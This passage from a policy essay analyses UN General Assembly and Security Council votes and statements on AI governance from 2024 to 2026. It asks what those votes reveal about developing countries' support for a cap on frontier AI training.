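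Another reason for caution is that only 121 of 193 members recorded a position. The other 72 may have had no objection, no view or no delegate present, so neither side can count them as supporters.

### Limits on weapons

Developing countries have voted for limits on some military uses of AI. On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea.

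The Assembly adopted two more texts on military AI that day. One, on the implications for peace and security, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but committed states only to informal exchanges in Geneva. The other, on lethal autonomous weapons, passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, including China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. It encouraged governments to finish preparing the elements of an international instrument, with future negotiations in mind.

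The UN has only about 60 members outside the Group of 77, so even if all of them voted for the text that received 167 votes, more than 100 of the group's members must have voted for it too. So developing countries as a whole clearly don't reject international action on AI whenever someone raises a security risk.

However, most of them gave up little by supporting these limits. Ghana has no nuclear command system, so it gave up nothing by asking nuclear powers to keep theirs under human control. We can't infer from its vote for a limit on the leaders whether it would accept one that might eventually bind Ghana. A frontier-first training limit would also bind the leaders first, so the nuclear text's 118 votes suggest that such a limit could be popular. The difficulty is getting the leaders to agree, since six of the text's nine opponents have nuclear weapons.

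The American position also changed quickly. In 2024, the First Committee passed a similar text on military AI by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported the 2024 text but opposed the 2025 one. American diplomats feared "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime".

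The risk of accidental war had not fallen in the meantime, but a new administration had taken office and wanted to win what it called a race for global dominance in AI. If an American vote reflects the US government's strategy more than the danger, the same may be true of votes by Russia, China or Kenya.

### Two descriptions of one Russian draft

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57 on November 24, 2026. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft. The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

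*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that the draft opposes control of AI by a small group of countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, came close to the ladder-pulling charge when he said that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations".

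The draft has a much milder title, which, according to the Russian news site 72news, is about supporting the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Its 13 points affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI and call for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. The text does not cover military uses. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it would cap training, forbid a cap or guarantee late developers a right to build frontier AI.

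The 79 votes can't fairly be counted as votes against AI limits, as Chumakov's description might suggest, or as votes for scientific assessment of AI's risks, as the draft's title might suggest. A delegation could support the draft for either reason, or because it usually votes with Russia or China.

### How did the regions vote?

The reported votes don't split neatly between rich and poor countries. The table includes countries whose side was given in news reports or delegates' statements, and counts the four co-sponsors as supporters.

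| Region | Supported the draft | Voted against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Burkina Faso, Egypt | None reported | Zambia |
| Asia and the Middle East | China, India, Iran, North Korea, Qatar | Japan | None reported |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Mexico, Nicaragua | Paraguay | None reported |
| Europe, North America and Oceania | Belarus, Russia | United States, Canada, Britain, EU members, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand | None reported |

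The names of several supporters, including Egypt, Iran and Qatar, come from the Russian news site Nakanune. If all 27 EU members voted as the EU's statement implies, the table includes 36 of the 57 opponents. Many of the other 21 are probably European states and American allies, but some could be developing countries like Paraguay.

The table also covers only a small part of Africa, so it can't show how the continent voted. The totals are still enough to test Russia's claim to speak for the developing world. Russia and Belarus are not in the Group of 77, so at most 77 of the votes for the draft came from the group's members. More than 50 other members opposed it, abstained or were absent.

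Russia's claim has more support when counted by population rather than by country. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, and Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico add several hundred million. But India's government decides how its UN mission votes, and few Indians will have heard of the draft.

### Objections about procedure

The delegates' explanations were mostly about UN procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies, while Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus.

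Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because no funding was in place for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating, using and setting rules for AI.

Zambia's objection supports neither great power's account. Zambia did not accept that a text about inclusion was enough if its officials couldn't afford to attend the meeting. A treaty that gave Zambia a vote on renewing a training cap would have the same problem unless it also paid for Zambian experts to study the evidence and travel to the negotiations.

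None of the explanations EconoTimes reports mentions a training limit or describes AI as too dangerous or not dangerous enough. But procedure may not have been the only motive, because a government that dislikes a text or its author for other reasons may prefer to complain about procedure.

### Same subject, different sponsor

The votes on the panel suggest that Russia's authorship of the draft mattered a good deal. In February the EU voted to appoint the panel and praised it. In November the EU opposed a draft that, according to its title, supported the same panel. The EU could reject a Russian text without having changed its mind about AI.

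The Second Committee had also approved a text on information and communications technology for development in 2025. Only Argentina and the United States voted against it, and only Israel abstained, according to the United Nations. So European governments can support a text that connects technology with development, but they are more likely to object when Russia adds a contested claim about who should govern that technology.

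At the same 2026 meeting, the committee approved a draft on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to 3. The United States said it could not support the draft because it referred to meetings in Tehran, which is not an objection to tackling dust storms. Similarly, a vote against a Russian text on AI is weak evidence that a government opposes access for poor countries, and a vote for it is weak evidence that a government opposes safety rules.

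Russia opposed all three military AI texts adopted in December 2025, as did North Korea, a co-sponsor of the 2026 draft. Most developing countries supported at least one of the three, which also suggests that their votes on the Russian draft do not show agreement with Russia's view of AI limits.

### What the Security Council heard

On September 23, 2026, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Security Council about advanced AI. The governments that replied disagreed mainly about who should act.

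Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, gave the most relevant reply from a developing country with an elected seat on the UN Security Council. He said that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence. He argued that any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability falls "squarely within the purview of the Council". But he warned against both too much and too little regulation, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports.

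Liberia's statement fairly clearly expresses concern about the danger. It is much less clear evidence of support for a training limit, since someone who fears both kinds of error could favour such a limit, safety tests or neither. Liberia also can't speak for the Council's other elected members from developing regions that year, which were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia.

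China's Fu Cong warned against major powers using their AI dominance to pursue "digital hegemony". He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted more open-source cooperation. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he also asked for stronger regulation, cross-border cooperation and emergency response arrangements. China appealed to late developers by supporting wider access to AI, and it endorsed rules in general terms but did not offer to cap its own frontier training at a particular level.

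The United States rejected a global regulator, and Kratsios wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practices. According to the Russian technology site CNews, Donald Trump had told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there. That ambition is poor evidence that the United States is using international limits to pull up the ladder, since his government opposed them.

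Altman told the Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", and Reuters reports that he called for international cooperation. Amodei wanted agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. Many late developers could accept these rules without giving up any model training of their own. Bengio made the strongest demand, a licence for frontier AI, but he attended as an expert and had no vote.

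### China's new organisation

China has also been building an institution outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 after China proposed a body to coordinate policy and build capacity, and Mills says it is aimed particularly at the Global South. In October, China added its Xiong'an Vision, which calls for open-source cooperation to give Africa, Asia and Latin America fairer access to frontier AI and a voice in making the rules.

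Joining such a body is better evidence of a country's demand for AI capacity than of its views on limits. Members can reasonably expect training courses, technical help and better relations with Beijing, and a government could want all of these and still support a worldwide cap on frontier training. Another government could oppose a cap but stay out because it feared depending on China.

The organisation could still affect a treaty. If China supplies models and computing power to many countries, those countries may hesitate to support a limit that China opposes. The United States would have similar influence over countries that rely on its companies. A late-developing country that wants an independent vote on AI limits has good reason to take help from both, preferably in forms that neither can quickly withdraw.

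### Has anyone voted on a training limit?

No General Assembly vote from 2024 to 2026 tested a cap on frontier training. The main texts asked for other things.

| Text | Result | Most it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| American resolution, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Safe and trustworthy AI that supports development |
| Chinese resolution, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
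| AI and nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions | Human control over nuclear command systems |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions | Informal exchanges in Geneva |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions | Preparation for possible negotiations |
| Scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | The appointment of 40 experts |
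| Russian draft, November 2026 (in committee) | 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | Support for the panel and Dialogue, and wider access |

Mills reports that Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a September 2026 declaration that called for mandatory tests of frontier AI before release and raised the idea of an oversight body like the IAEA. The declaration says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The United States, China and Britain did not sign it.

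A regulator could use a test before release to stop a model from reaching the public, but such a test does not cap training. Mills is also a weak source for the details. Mills writes in the same article that the United States has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it did so in September 2024. The declaration may be the same initiative as the statement that South Africa and Turkey joined that week, although the reported number of countries differs slightly. Even if the account is right, 22 signatures would leave out most developing countries.

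Defenders of limits can fairly cite this record to show that many developing countries take AI's dangers seriously and accept international action on them, while critics can fairly cite it to show that those countries keep asking for technology and a role in writing the rules. The record does not support stronger claims from either side. Kenya did not commit to a cap of 10^26 FLOP by signing at Bletchley, nor did India commit to opposing one by voting for the Russian draft.

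### A vote that would settle more

A vote on a whole resolution can hide what governments think about its parts. Suppose a draft both caps frontier training and guarantees poor countries access to existing models. Kenya might want both, India might want only the access, and a third country might want only the cap. If all three vote yes because they like the package well enough, the total will look like firm support for the cap.

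UN members can vote on individual paragraphs instead, and they often do. In 2025 the First Committee adopted 63 resolutions and decisions, but delegations requested 160 votes on those proposals or parts of them. An AI resolution could use the same practice to ask governments three things separately:

- whether all states, including the leaders, should stop training above a stated level from a stated date
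- whether the leading states should guarantee others access to capable existing models
- whether the limit should end unless most parties vote to renew it

Ghana and Uruguay, for example, could sponsor the resolution, since neither trains frontier AI. Their sponsorship wouldn't stop the United States or China from lobbying, but fewer governments could treat the vote as a choice between the two.

A hundred countries with no prospect of training a frontier model might readily approve a cap that would restrict only foreign companies. The votes of India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia would be better evidence on the ladder-pulling charge, because a cap could one day stop them from doing something they were able to do. If those four approved the cap only when it came with access and a renewal vote, negotiators would know which terms mattered to the countries with the most to lose. If they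 rejected it even with those terms, the cap's defenders could no longer claim to speak for them.
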